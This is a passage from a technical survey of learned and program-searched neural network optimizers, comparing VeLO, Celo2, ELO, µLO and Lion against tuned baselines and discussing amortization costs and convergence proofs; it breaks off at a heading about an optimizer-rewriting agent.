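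| Workload | Training: best baseline | Training: VeLO | Validation: best baseline | Validation: VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1220 (NAdamW) | 0.1229 | 0.1237 (Adam, NAdamW) | 0.1240 |
| FastMRI | 0.2692 (NAdam) | 0.2804 | 0.2850 (Adam) | 0.2851 |
| ImageNet | 0.0470 (Adam, NAdamW) | 0.1046 | 1.6345 (NAdamW) | **1.5017** |
| OGBG | 0.0165 (Adam) | **0.0153** | 0.0462 (Nesterov) | 0.0522 |

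VeLO had the lowest training loss on OGBG and the lowest validation loss on ImageNet, and its validation loss on FastMRI was effectively tied for the lowest. It had the highest validation loss on OGBG, but validation loss is a poor guide to performance on that task. Nesterov's method had the lowest validation loss there but scored only 23.0 on average precision, the benchmark's own measure, compared with 27.6 for VeLO and 27.7 for NAdamW.

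Rezk and colleagues also measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target. Each target was the best median result that any optimizer had achieved after 75% of the budget. The next table gives times in seconds, and a dash means the optimizer ran out of time. The last two columns show VeLO with its planned number of steps set to 100% and 75% of what it could complete in the time allowed.

| Target | Adam | NAdamW | VeLO, 100% | VeLO, 75% |
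|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo, training | 3,746 | 6,232 | – | 6,088 |
| FastMRI, training | 5,817 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, training | 48,341 | 70,831 | – | – |
| OGBG, training | 9,277 | – | 13,215 | – |
| Criteo, validation | 7,644 | 6,939 | – | – |
| FastMRI, validation | – | – | 5,728 | 5,913 |
| ImageNet, validation | – | 63,502 | 62,587 | 58,713 |
| OGBG, validation | – | – | 8,779 | 7,238 |

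Adam reached all four training targets and was the fastest each time, while VeLO reached one of them with either setting. On validation, VeLO reached three of the four targets, more than any baseline. The benchmark's overall speed score is 1 for an optimizer that is always fastest. For training, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. For validation, VeLO scored 0.71, NAdamW 0.49 and Adam 0.24.

Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO did well on validation because it reduced the training loss less effectively and so overfitted less. VeLO's steps are also slower, so it completed fewer of them in the time allowed, which had an effect like stopping early. Slower steps cannot be the whole explanation, because VeLO was the only optimizer to reach all four validation targets when each had the same number of steps instead of the same time. However, untuned baselines are easy to beat on validation. On ImageNet,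 runs with tuned settings reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for VeLO.

### The planned number of steps

Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO does have a hyperparameter that needs tuning, the planned number of steps, because changing it changed which targets VeLO reached. On OGBG with the 75% setting, VeLO made faster progress at first but ended with a training score of 72.6, below the target of 75.9.

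The Criteo result is less convincing. Only the 75% setting reached the training target in time, but its average final loss was slightly higher than the 100% setting's, and the difference was within the variation between runs. Both settings reached the target in the test with a fixed number of steps, where it was looser by less than 0.0004.

Hand-designed schedules also need a planned length. The default schedules for Adam, NAdam and NAdamW ran for 75% of the benchmark's suggested number of steps, so the 75% setting is arguably the fairer comparison for VeLO. VeLO still reached only one training target at that setting, so the main result does not change.

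### Weighing the two evaluations

The two evaluations tested different things. VeLOdrome consists of small tasks similar to those in meta-training, so it mainly measures in-distribution performance. The high speedups there are good evidence that VeLO works on small, familiar networks, especially for someone who can't do many tuning runs, but weaker evidence that it works on networks in general.

Rezk and colleagues used more kinds of baseline than the earlier MLCommons test, which used only a tuned Adam, but they did not tune any of them. This makes it more striking that VeLO sometimes did worse than the baselines on training loss, since tuning for training loss could only have helped them. But four workloads are very few, and the two MLCommons tests shared only ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and OGBG. Rezk and colleagues say they chose workloads close to VeLO's meta-training tasks, on the grounds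 that graph networks and recommendation models contain fully connected layers, whereas Metz and colleagues regard graph networks as out-of-distribution. VeLO trailed furthest in training on ImageNet, where the runs lasted 150,000 steps or more, about the length at which its performance had begun to decline in earlier tests.

OGBG was VeLO's worst workload in the first test but its only win on training loss in the second. In the first test, about half of 20 Adam runs with different settings beat VeLO, so its win in the second may depend on Adam's default settings.

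### When the training cost pays off

VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months can be worthwhile only if later users save more computation than that. This is the amortization argument. Fahy, Golbabaee and Ehrhardt (2024), in *Greedy Learning to Optimize with Convergence Guarantees*, state the condition for a learned optimizer that solves M new problems:

M > C_train / (C_base − C_learned)

C_train is the cost of meta-training, and C_base and C_learned are the average costs of solving one problem with the baseline and with the learned optimizer. The formula comes from requiring the learned optimizer's total cost over M problems, C_train + M × C_learned, to be less than the baseline's, M × C_base.

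Training VeLO took about 2.9 million TPU-hours (C_train). Suppose Adam needs one hour for a task, which is slightly more than any VeLOdrome task takes. The table shows how many tasks VeLO would have to train to break even under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Hours saved per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO needs a quarter of the steps, at the same time per step | 0.75 | 3.9 million |
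| VeLO needs a quarter of the steps, but each takes twice as long | 0.5 | 5.8 million |
| As in the first row, but Adam needs 15 runs to find its learning rate | 14.75 | 198,000 |

Most of the potential saving therefore comes from avoiding tuning, and someone who already has good settings for Adam saves much less. Larger jobs would also help. Saving 10% on runs of 10,000 TPU-hours would recover the meta-training compute after about 2,900 runs. But VeLO tends to fall behind on large models, and when C_learned is higher than C_base, that compute is never recovered. Rezk and colleagues add that savings on the meta-training tasks do not count, because those tasks have already been solved. The argument therefore depends on how well VeLO works on new tasks.

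Specialized learned optimizers can make up for their training time much sooner. Fahy and colleagues trained a simple optimizer for sharpening blurred images in 52 minutes on one graphics card. If it saved one second per image, it would make up those 52 minutes after 3,120 images.

### How weak baselines inflate speedups

More recent studies of hand-designed optimizers show how much a speedup can depend on the baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The usual baseline is AdamW (Adam with weight decay), and many earlier papers took its settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that only matched well-tuned AdamW could therefore have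 appeared twice as fast when compared with the original recipe.

Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer one setting at a time, trying a range of values and keeping any that clearly lowered the loss, until no further change helped. To measure speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss for different amounts of training data, then used it to calculate how much data AdamW would need to match each other optimizer's loss.

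Several of these optimizers were said to give a twofold speedup, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The fastest, including Muon, multiply the gradient by matrices instead of scaling each entry separately. Their advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and at that size they no longer improved results on downstream tests.

Comparing optimizers under the same settings can mislead, because the best settings can differ between them. The best weight decay, for example, was about 0.6 for Lion but 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing them in the middle of a run can also mislead, because their ranking can change as the learning rate falls. This matters for VeLO, whose loss often drops sharply at the very end.

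Three papers from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* compared optimizers on four tasks, using models with 17 to 137 million parameters. On two tasks, no optimizer beat AdamW once AdamW was tuned equally carefully. On a third, the improvements were tiny. Muon and another matrix-based method won clearly only on the fourth, a language task. *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline should tune, including the warm-up length, decay schedule and batch size, and recommends comparable tuning budgets for all optimizers. *OmniOpt* adds that an automatic method may have advantages other than a lower final loss, such as working over a wider range of learning rates or leaving users fewer decisions about schedules.

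Because optimizers like VeLO run without tuning, a fair comparison has to count the compute used to tune the baseline. The stronger baseline that lowered VeLO's median speedup on VeLOdrome required trying 56 settings per task, compared with one run of VeLO.

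## Celo2 and ELO, small learned optimizers applied to much larger models

VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on large models despite 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports better results on such models with an optimizer that took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train. The optimizer was meta-trained on four tiny image classifiers and tested on models as large as a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times the size of those classifiers. But it also uses several steps from hand-designed optimizers, so part of this transfer may come from those steps rather than from learning.

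### Why a hand-designed descent term helps

Learned optimizers often diverge on long runs or unfamiliar networks. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, analyzed this problem on a noisy quadratic. Its solution shifts randomly around zero at every step, much as a neural network's loss changes from one batch of data to the next. Their update adds a hand-designed gradient step of size α to a learned step:

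x(t+1) = x(t) − (αI + P) ∇f(x(t))

Here P is a trained matrix. If H describes the curvature, each step multiplies x by the following matrix, apart from the noise:

A = I − (αI + P)H

The run is stable if every eigenvalue of A is below one in absolute value. Harrison and colleagues prove that none exceeds one if the eigenvalues of P all lie between −α and 2/L − α, where L is the largest curvature. They state the theorem for any diagonalizable P with real eigenvalues, but the proof needs P to be symmetric. If P isn't symmetric, the run can diverge even when P meets the theorem's stated conditions.

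Suppose the curvature is 1 and P is −0.1, so the learned part moves slightly uphill. On its own, the learned part multiplies the error by 1.1 at each step, or by almost 14,000 over 100 steps. Adding a descent term with α = 0.2 lowers the factor to 0.9, which leaves less than 0.003% of the error after 100 steps.

The descent term lowers both ends of the permitted range for P by α, so the range stays equally wide. Without the term, the range starts at zero, so even a slightly uphill P causes divergence. With it, the range includes small values of either sign, which an untrained network is likely to produce. The disadvantage is that P cannot be as large.

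The descent term also makes meta-training easier, because the meta-gradient explodes when A is unstable. In a test with two variables, a good choice of α gave nearly optimal results within 1,000 meta-training updates, while poor choices needed up to 100 times as many or failed.

Harrison and colleagues then modified an existing optimizer, a 197-parameter network that computes a change to each weight. Their version, STAR, adds a step of learned size based on Adam and momentum. It also divides the network's output by a running estimate of the gradient's size, and meta-training penalizes large optimizer parameters.

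STAR remained stable in runs almost 100 times as long as the 2,000 steps used in meta-training. After meta-training on a single small network that classified pictures of clothing, it could train a transformer with 175 times as many parameters, on which the original optimizer diverged. Compared with a version that kept only the hand-designed step and its learned size, STAR did much better on some unfamiliar tasks but not on others.

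### Celo and µLO

*Celo* (2025) splits the learned optimizer into two parts. A small network proposes the change to each weight, and an LSTM sets one overall step size from the loss and the progress of the run. Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues trained the network first, froze it, and then trained the LSTM. Training took 24 GPU-hours in total.

The four meta-training tasks used a classifier with one hidden layer of 32 units and standard image datasets, with the images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels. To get more variety from so few tasks, meta-training used the random scaling of Lv and colleagues, but with a single factor between 0.001 and 1,000 for the whole network.

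They tested Celo on 17 other tasks, in runs of 2,000 steps. Each run's score is the best Adam run's final loss divided by the tested optimizer's final loss, so a score above 1 means the optimizer beat tuned Adam. The table gives the average over the middle half of the scores.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Celo | 1.20 |
| No random scaling in meta-training | 1.07 |
| Adam's update in place of the learned one, with a learned step size | 1.06 |
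| Learned update without the learned step size | 0.99 |
| Both parts trained together | 0.89 |
| Smaller VeLO, trained on the same four tasks | 1.00 |

The learned update and the learned step size both helped on these small tasks. However, the later Celo2 paper reports that Celo fails on large-scale tasks, and attributes the failure to the learned schedule.

*μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different obstacle, the width of the network's layers. The best step size usually changes as layers get wider, so an optimizer trained on narrow networks may take steps of the wrong size on wide ones. The maximal update parametrization scales the initial weights and the updates with width, so that the same settings work at every width. Thérien and colleagues derived this parametrization for two learned-optimizer designs.

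With equal meta-training compute, the resulting optimizers did much better on wide networks than versions without the rules. In 2024, Thérien and colleagues reported that these optimizers, each trained in less than 250 GPU-hours, often matched or beat VeLO on wide networks. They also found unexpected gains on networks five times as deep as those in meta-training, and in runs 25 times as long.

### How Celo2 computes an update

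Celo2 keeps Celo's small network but leaves the step size and its schedule to the user. For each weight matrix, one step works as follows:

1. Celo2 updates its running averages. It keeps three of the gradient over different time scales, one of the squared gradient, and several of the squared gradient's average in each row and column.
2. It builds a list of inputs for each weight from these averages, the gradient and the weight itself. It divides each input by its root mean square (RMS) over the matrix, which removes differences in scale.
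3. A network with two hidden layers of eight units reads the list and proposes a change to the weight. The same network serves every weight.
4. Newton-Schulz iteration orthogonalizes the matrix of proposed changes.
5. Celo2 divides the result by its RMS, so that the entries have an RMS of 1.
6. It multiplies this matrix by the user's step size and subtracts it from the weights. The user can also add weight decay.

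If D(t) is the matrix from the fifth step, η(t) the step size and λ the weight decay, the update is

W(t+1) = W(t) − η(t) D(t) − η(t) λ W(t)

AdamW updates parameters that do not form a matrix, such as biases. In language models, it also updates the embeddings, the vectors that represent words.

Orthogonalization comes from Muon, which applies it to a running average of the gradient. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Orthogonalization keeps the patterns but makes their strengths nearly equal, so that a few strong patterns do not dominate the update. Newton-Schulz iteration does this using only matrix multiplication. It scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, and then repeats this calculation five times:

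X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each round turns a strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. If a matrix has two patterns, one 10 times as strong as the other, their strengths after five rounds are about 0.70 and 0.71.

Meta-training used Celo's four tasks, random scaling, and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues estimated the meta-gradient with persistent evolution strategies, which update the optimizer every 50 steps instead of once per run. The run continues after each update, and the method keeps a running sum of the random changes it has made to the optimizer during that run. This lets it link later losses to earlier changes, which avoids the bias that short segments otherwise cause.

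### Results against AdamW, VeLO and Muon

On the 1.3-billion-parameter language model, Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO. It also beat both at training a vision transformer on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. There it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's meta-training had included vision transformers and ImageNet images. In reinforcement learning on three Atari games, Celo2 did about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

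The optimizers received different amounts of tuning on the language models:

| Optimizer | Tuning |
|---|---|
| Celo2 | 7 learning rates and 3 weight decays |
| AdamW | Learning rates from earlier, larger searches, and additional weight decays |
| Muon (124 million parameters only) | 10 learning rates, with weight decay fixed at 0.1 |
| VeLO | None |

VeLO is designed to run without tuning, so the comparison with it measures how well Celo2 performs for a user willing to tune it. The comparison with AdamW was fairer, but one detail favored Celo2. Celo2's network was not trained on language modeling, but Moudgil and colleagues chose some of its design settings by testing them on a 30-million-parameter language model. One of these was the decay rate for the average of squared gradients, for which 0.95 worked best. They left AdamW's equivalent setting at 0.999.

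The Celo2 paper compares Celo2 with Muon only on the 124-million-parameter model. Celo2's final loss was 3.368 and Muon's was 3.356. Multiplying Celo2's orthogonalized updates by 0.2, as the paper's version of Muon does, lowered its loss to 3.35588, against 3.35636 for Muon. A difference of 0.0005 is too small to show that either optimizer is better.

Celo2's time and memory requirements are moderate. Orthogonalization multiplies the running time by about 1.3, although this varies by task. Celo2 stores about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, compared with three for Adam.

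### ELO and training on later steps

Celo2's meta-training runs always start from random weights, so much of the computation goes into early steps that the optimizer soon handles well. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, from July 2026, proposes a training method called ELO that shifts this computation to later steps.

After each meta-training run, ELO finds the step where the loss was lowest, before the run stalled or diverged. It saves the complete state at that step, including the network's weights and the optimizer's running averages. The next run has an 80% chance of resuming from the saved state and otherwise starts afresh. Each run lasts at most 2,000 steps, but repeated resumption takes the optimizer much further. In a test with a 90% chance of resuming, the furthest point reached was step 91,221.

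An untrained optimizer tends to fail in these late stages, so ELO begins by imitating an expert, a hand-designed optimizer. Let a be the fraction of meta-training completed. At each step, both optimizers propose new weights, and the run continues from a weighted average:

new weights = (1 − a) × expert's proposal + a × learned optimizer's proposal

The meta-training loss changes in the same proportion, from an imitation loss to the loss of the network being trained. The imitation loss compares the two updates by direction, with weight 0.7, and by length, with weight 0.3. The expert has no influence by the end, so the learned optimizer can improve on it. Earlier work on LSTM optimizers alternated between imitation and ordinary meta-training instead of blending them.

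ELO worked best when it combined resuming and imitation. Resuming alone made meta-training unstable and gave poor results on a 30-million-parameter language model, but imitation alone helped substantially. Muon was the best expert for Celo2, while Adam was the best for a simpler network that does not use orthogonalization. Meta-training Celo2 took about 6.4 hours on one H100 graphics card with ELO, compared with 5.2 hours without it.

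The researchers tried seven learning rates for each optimizer and chose its weight decay from four values. On GPT-2 language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, Celo2 trained with ELO had the lowest loss, ahead of AdamW, Muon and ordinary Celo2. On a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), Muon had the lowest loss, though Celo2 trained with ELO still did considerably better than ordinary Celo2. The next table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

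| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |
| Simpler network | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| Simpler network with ELO | 74.08 | 75.15 |
| Celo2 | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2 with ELO | **76.11** | **76.42** |

The image tests did not include Muon. The learned optimizers needed stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than AdamW to avoid overfitting, so the researchers tuned the augmentation separately for each method.

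The result at 1.3 billion parameters matters most to anyone training large models. The Celo2 paper does not compare its optimizer with Muon at that size, and in the ELO tests the learned optimizer's lead over Muon disappeared there. The researchers acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest combining ELO with µLO's scaling rules but have not yet tested this.

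### Recombining old gradients

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, October 2026) restricted the learned part further. Its network only determines how to combine past gradients and does not produce a change to each weight.

The optimizer stores the latest gradient in one slot and averages of older gradients in the others. These averages cover separate periods of up to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, so six slots hold a record of 63 steps. Each further slot roughly doubles the length of the record. If S(h) is the average in slot h, the update to a group of up to 256 weights is

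change = −s [ a(1)S(1) + a(2)S(2) + … ]

A network with 37,389 parameters sets the coefficients a(h), which are nonnegative and sum to 1, and the scale s, which lies between 0 and 2. Ordinary momentum also combines past gradients, but its coefficients follow a fixed pattern. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with at most 8,450 parameters.

Choi and colleagues tested the optimizer on small language models, a vision transformer, and nine combinations of graph network and dataset. They tuned Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum for each task, but did not tune any of the learned optimizers. The first two columns give the loss, where lower is better, and the last two give accuracy in percent.

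| Optimizer | BERT-Tiny | GPT-Tiny | Vision transformer | Graph networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination | **3.462** | 4.280 | 31.15 | **76.44** |
| Tuned Adam | 3.636 | 4.270 | 32.40 | 74.21 |
| Tuned momentum | 4.118 | 4.442 | 32.71 | 76.22 |
| VeLO | 3.846 | **4.229** | **35.20** | 75.38 |
| µLO | 3.808 | 4.543 | 20.46 | 76.43 |
| Celo2 | 5.162 | 4.540 | 15.88 | 74.49 |

On the language models, the recombination method used Adam for the embeddings and output layer. When it trained all the parameters itself, its losses rose to 3.755 and 4.330, both worse than tuned Adam's. The tuned baselines also ran without learning-rate decay, although decay usually improves their results.

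The method tied with Adam on BERT-Base (109.5 million parameters) at a loss of 7.410. That is about twice the loss of the much smaller BERT-Tiny, so neither optimizer seems to have trained BERT-Base well, and the tie is weak evidence that the method scales.

Across all 12 tasks, Celo2 did 6% worse on average than Adam with its standard settings. But Celo2 requires the user to choose a step size, and Choi and colleagues used fixed values. For the vision transformer they used 0.001, about 20 times the best value Moudgil and colleagues found for their own, larger vision transformer. The test therefore shows how Celo2 performs without tuning, but is weak evidence about the quality of its learned update. VeLO, which sets its own step size, did much better than Celo2 in this test.

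### How much the hand-designed parts contribute

The comparison between Celo2 and Muon on the 124-million-parameter model is also the cleanest test of what the learned network adds. With the 0.2 factor, both optimizers use the same orthogonalization, normalization and weight decay, and both use Adam for the remaining parameters. The only difference is that Celo2 orthogonalizes the network's proposed update, while Muon orthogonalizes a running average of the gradient. Celo2 had the lower loss for most of the run, but the final losses were practically the same. At least on this task, the learned network wasn't needed to reach that final loss.

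Other ablations in the Celo2 paper used a simpler version without orthogonalization, in which the learned network updated every parameter. All of them trained the 30-million-parameter language model.

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Normalized updates in meta-training and use | 3.812 |
| Normalized updates in use only | 3.992 |
| No normalization of updates | 3.961 |
| No random scaling in meta-training | 4.417 |

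Normalization helped only when the network had also trained with it, so a hand-designed step cannot simply repair a poorly trained network. Removing random scaling, which affects only meta-training, hurt performance most. The simpler version also trained the 124-million-parameter model stably, so orthogonalization is not needed to transfer to a model of that size. Orthogonalization does lower the loss, as does using Adam for non-matrix parameters, even when Moudgil and colleagues added them only after meta-training.

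ELO gives the best evidence that a learned update can do more than replace momentum, since it beat Muon on both GPT-2 models, though its best version started by imitating Muon. Hand-designed parts and human choices of step size thus account for much of the transfer to large models. The learned network's contribution is clearest on smaller models, and no test has yet shown it beating Muon at 1.3 billion parameters.

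### What normalization guarantees

None of these papers proves that its optimizer converges on neural networks, but Celo2's normalization does provide a simple bound. Without weight decay, a step changes the entries of a matrix by an RMS of at most η(t), whatever the network proposes. The total movement over T steps cannot exceed the sum of the individual movements:

RMS of W(T) − W(0) ≤ η(0) + η(1) + … + η(T−1)

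The ImageNet test ran for 50,000 steps with a peak step size of 0.000046. A schedule that rises linearly and then follows a cosine curve down to zero averages half its peak, so the bound is about 1.15. In the noisy quadratic of Harrison and colleagues, an unstable optimizer made the error grow exponentially, whereas normalized steps of constant size can make it grow at most linearly.

Weight decay also moves the weights toward zero, so the bound on total movement no longer holds. But as long as η(t)λ is at most 1, the RMS of the weights never exceeds the larger of its starting value and 1/λ. For a weight decay of λ = 0.1, 1/λ is 10.

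These bounds do not imply convergence to a minimum, as the function f(x) = ½x² shows. A normalized step in one dimension always has length η. If η is constant and x starts at η/2, even downhill steps make x alternate between η/2 and −η/2 forever. If the step sizes shrink and sum to 1.15, x converges, but a run that starts at 10 cannot get below 8.85. The network could also output uphill steps, which could take x from 1 to 2.15 and raise the loss from 0.5 to 2.31 without violating the bound.

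Orthogonalization can turn a proposal that would lower the loss into an update that raises it. Suppose the gradient for a 2 × 2 matrix is diag(1, 5) and the network proposes diag(10, −1). Subtracting a small multiple of the proposal lowers the loss, because its inner product with the gradient, 10 × 1 − 1 × 5 = 5, is positive. Exact orthogonalization changes the proposal to diag(1, −1). The inner product is then 1 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −4, so subtracting a small multiple of the new matrix raises the loss. A convergence proof would need a condition that links each final update to the gradient, and Celo2 has no such condition.

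## Update rules written by program search and by AI agents

Celo2's update rule is a trained network, so people cannot read it and have trouble proving anything about it. Other researchers search for rules written as a formula or a short program. Such a rule runs without a network, and theorists can analyze it like any hand-designed method.

### Neural Optimizer Search

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, built update rules from ready-made parts, including the gradient g, its running average m, the signs of both, and the complete Adam update. A controller, an LSTM with 150 units, picks two parts, applies a simple function such as a square root to each, and combines the results, for example by multiplying them. The result is either the finished update or a new part for the next round. The search spaces typically contained between a million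 and 100 billion rules.

Bello and colleagues scored each rule by using it to train a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data. They then used reinforcement learning to make the controller more likely to produce rules that gave high validation accuracy. A search typically took less than a day on 100 CPUs.

Many of the rules it sampled contained sign(g) × sign(m), which is 1 when the gradient agrees with its running average and −1 when it does not. PowerSign, for example, is

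change = −α e^(sign(g) sign(m)) g

PowerSign multiplies a gradient step by about 2.72 when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and by about 0.37 when their signs differ. It did better than Adam on English-to-German translation but worse than Adam on a small language-modeling task. On a larger CIFAR-10 network with learning-rate decay, it only matched stochastic gradient descent.

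### How program search found Lion

The controller could combine running averages but could not change how they were computed. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, removed this limit by searching over whole programs. Each program receives the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, which it may update in any way. It can contain any number of statements and call any of 45 mathematical functions.

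Good programs are rare in this space. The best of more than two million random programs was still clearly worse than AdamW. The researchers therefore started with copies of AdamW and evolved them:

1. Pick two programs at random from a population of 1,000 and copy the better one.
2. Insert, delete or alter one statement in the copy.
3. Train a small model with the new program, for at most 20 minutes on one TPU, and record its validation score.
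4. Add the new program to the population and remove the oldest one.

About 90% of new programs were equivalent to earlier ones, so the search could reuse the earlier programs' scores. It still took about 3,000 TPU-days, or roughly 100 TPU-months. VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, but the comparison is inexact because TPU generations differ in speed.

The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times as large as the small tasks used for scoring. Each search reached a point after which new programs kept improving on the small tasks but got worse on a task about 500 times as large. Half of 50 searches reached this point early, and those that reached it late produced programs that generalized better. To select programs for transfer, Chen, Liang and colleagues tested promising ones on a task 10 times as large as the small tasks, then tested only those that beat the baseline on a task 100 times as large.

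They then simplified the winner by hand. They removed an arcsine and a clipping step because the results were just as good without them. The program also divided a number by the square root of its square, which leaves only its sign. The result was Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum":

c(t) = 0.9 m(t) + 0.1 g(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) − η [ sign(c(t)) + λ x(t) ]

m(t+1) = 0.99 m(t) + 0.01 g(t)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Apart from weight decay, Lion changes every weight by the same amount, η. Suppose the running average m for one weight is 0.02. If the new gradient is −0.1, the blend c is 0.008, so Lion lowers the weight by η. If the new gradient is −0.3, c is −0.012, so Lion raises the weight by η.

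Lion's two blending constants give it a long memory but let it react quickly to the current gradient. A small vision transformer reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion, about 78.2% with a version of Lion that used a single constant for both purposes, 78.9% with AdamW, and 77.4% with PowerSign. Lion stores one running average per weight instead of Adam's two, and its steps were usually 2 to 15% faster.

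### Gains and stated limits

Chen, Liang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both Lion and the baseline. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

| Test | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), ImageNet accuracy | 75.48 (AdamW) | 77.44 |
| The same with strong data augmentation | 80.12 (AdamW) | 80.77 |
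| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 76.34 (AdamW) | 76.45 |
| Image-text model, ImageNet accuracy without fine-tuning | 85.7 (Adafactor) | 88.3 |
| Diffusion model, FID | 4.7 (AdamW) | 4.1 |
| Language model with 7.5 billion parameters, average on 21 understanding tasks | 61.3 (Adafactor) | 61.7 |

With Lion, the diffusion model reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. On language models with up to 731 million parameters, Lion was up to twice as fast as AdamW. But on the 7.5-billion-parameter model, it had no advantage in perplexity, which the researchers consider arguably a more reliable measure than the task scores.

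The Lion paper also lists other cases where Lion brings little or no gain, including ResNets, training with strong augmentation, and very large, high-quality datasets. Lion probably has no advantage with batches smaller than 64. For ViT-B/16, the best batch size was 4,096 with Lion and 256 with AdamW. The search favored methods similar to existing ones because it began with AdamW and lacked the functions needed for advanced second-order methods.

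### What theorists have proved about Lion

Lion came with no convergence theorem. Later in 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, showed that it minimizes the loss f(x) subject to a limit on every weight:

minimize f(x), with |xᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every i

As in Celo2, weight decay keeps the weights bounded, but here the limit, 1/λ, applies to the size of each weight separately. If ηλ is below 1, a weight within the limit stays there, and each step multiplies any excess by at most 1 − ηλ. In a test with λ = 10, all the weights of a ResNet-18 were within the limit after about 200 steps.

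For f(x) = ½(x − 3)², a weight decay of λ = 0.5 limits x to 2, so Lion moves toward 2 instead of the minimum at 3. With λ = 0.2, the limit is 5, so the solution stays at 3. Adding the usual penalty (λ/2)x² to the loss with the same λ would move the solution to 2.5.

To analyze what happens within the limits, Chen, Liu and colleagues constructed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises during a run. The loss itself does not qualify, because momentum can carry the weights uphill. For infinitesimal steps, their function has the form

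H(x, m) = f(x) + C ( ‖m‖₁ − λ mᵀx )

where m averages the negative gradients and C is a nonnegative constant. Because λ|xᵢ| is at most 1, the part in parentheses is never negative, and it is zero when m is zero. Minimizing H therefore also minimizes f within the limits. The proof splits the change in H into terms that cancel and terms that cannot be positive, because the sign function never decreases.

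Their theorem for ordinary, finite steps assumes exact gradients, a loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and a second blending constant larger than the first. It uses a slightly different H. For a run that starts within the limits, it bounds the average of Δ(t), a measure of how far the run is from a stationary point:

average Δ(t) over T steps ≤ (H(0) − H(T)) / (ηT) + LηB/2

B is the average squared length of the step before multiplication by η. The last term does not shrink as the run gets longer, so with a fixed learning rate Lion is only guaranteed to get close to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.

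Later proofs allow random batches. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches stationary points of the unconstrained loss at the same rate as stochastic gradient descent. The proof requires settings that depend on the run length K, including ηλ ≤ 1/(2K), which keeps the weights away from their limits. The 7.5-billion-parameter model of Chen, Liang and colleagues met this condition on weight decay, with ηλ at 0.000001 and a maximum of 0.000005. In their ViT-B/16 run with strong augmentation, ηλ was almost 200 times the maximum for that run. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) drops earlier work's assumption that the loss grows without bound as the weights do.

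None of these results explains why Lion is sometimes faster than AdamW. A convergence rate that matches stochastic gradient descent cannot account for an advantage over Adam. The Lyapunov analysis guarantees convergence for Lion and for many variants that replace the sign with another function, but it does not predict which will be fastest. When Chen, Liu and colleagues tested several of these variants, the original sign function worked best on a vision transformer and GPT-2, but the trend reversed on ResNet-50.

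### Lion in later comparisons

On language models, Lion lost most of its advantage when the AdamW baseline was carefully tuned. Wen and colleagues found that Lion and other methods that scale each weight separately averaged less than 1.2 times the speed of tuned AdamW. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025), Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues tuned AdamW, Lion and Sophia separately and got similar results from all three. Lion needed the fewest GPU-hours, Sophia had the lowest loss, and AdamW did best on downstream tests.

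*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that two matrix-based optimizers, SOAP and Muon, consistently beat AdamW at training models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens. The comparison did not include Lion.

Sign-based updates have nevertheless reappeared in other searches. The evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) found a rule that combines sign-based updates with Adam's adaptive step sizes. The search scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps, so the rule may not suit longer training.

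### OPAL, an agent that rewrites the optimizer during training

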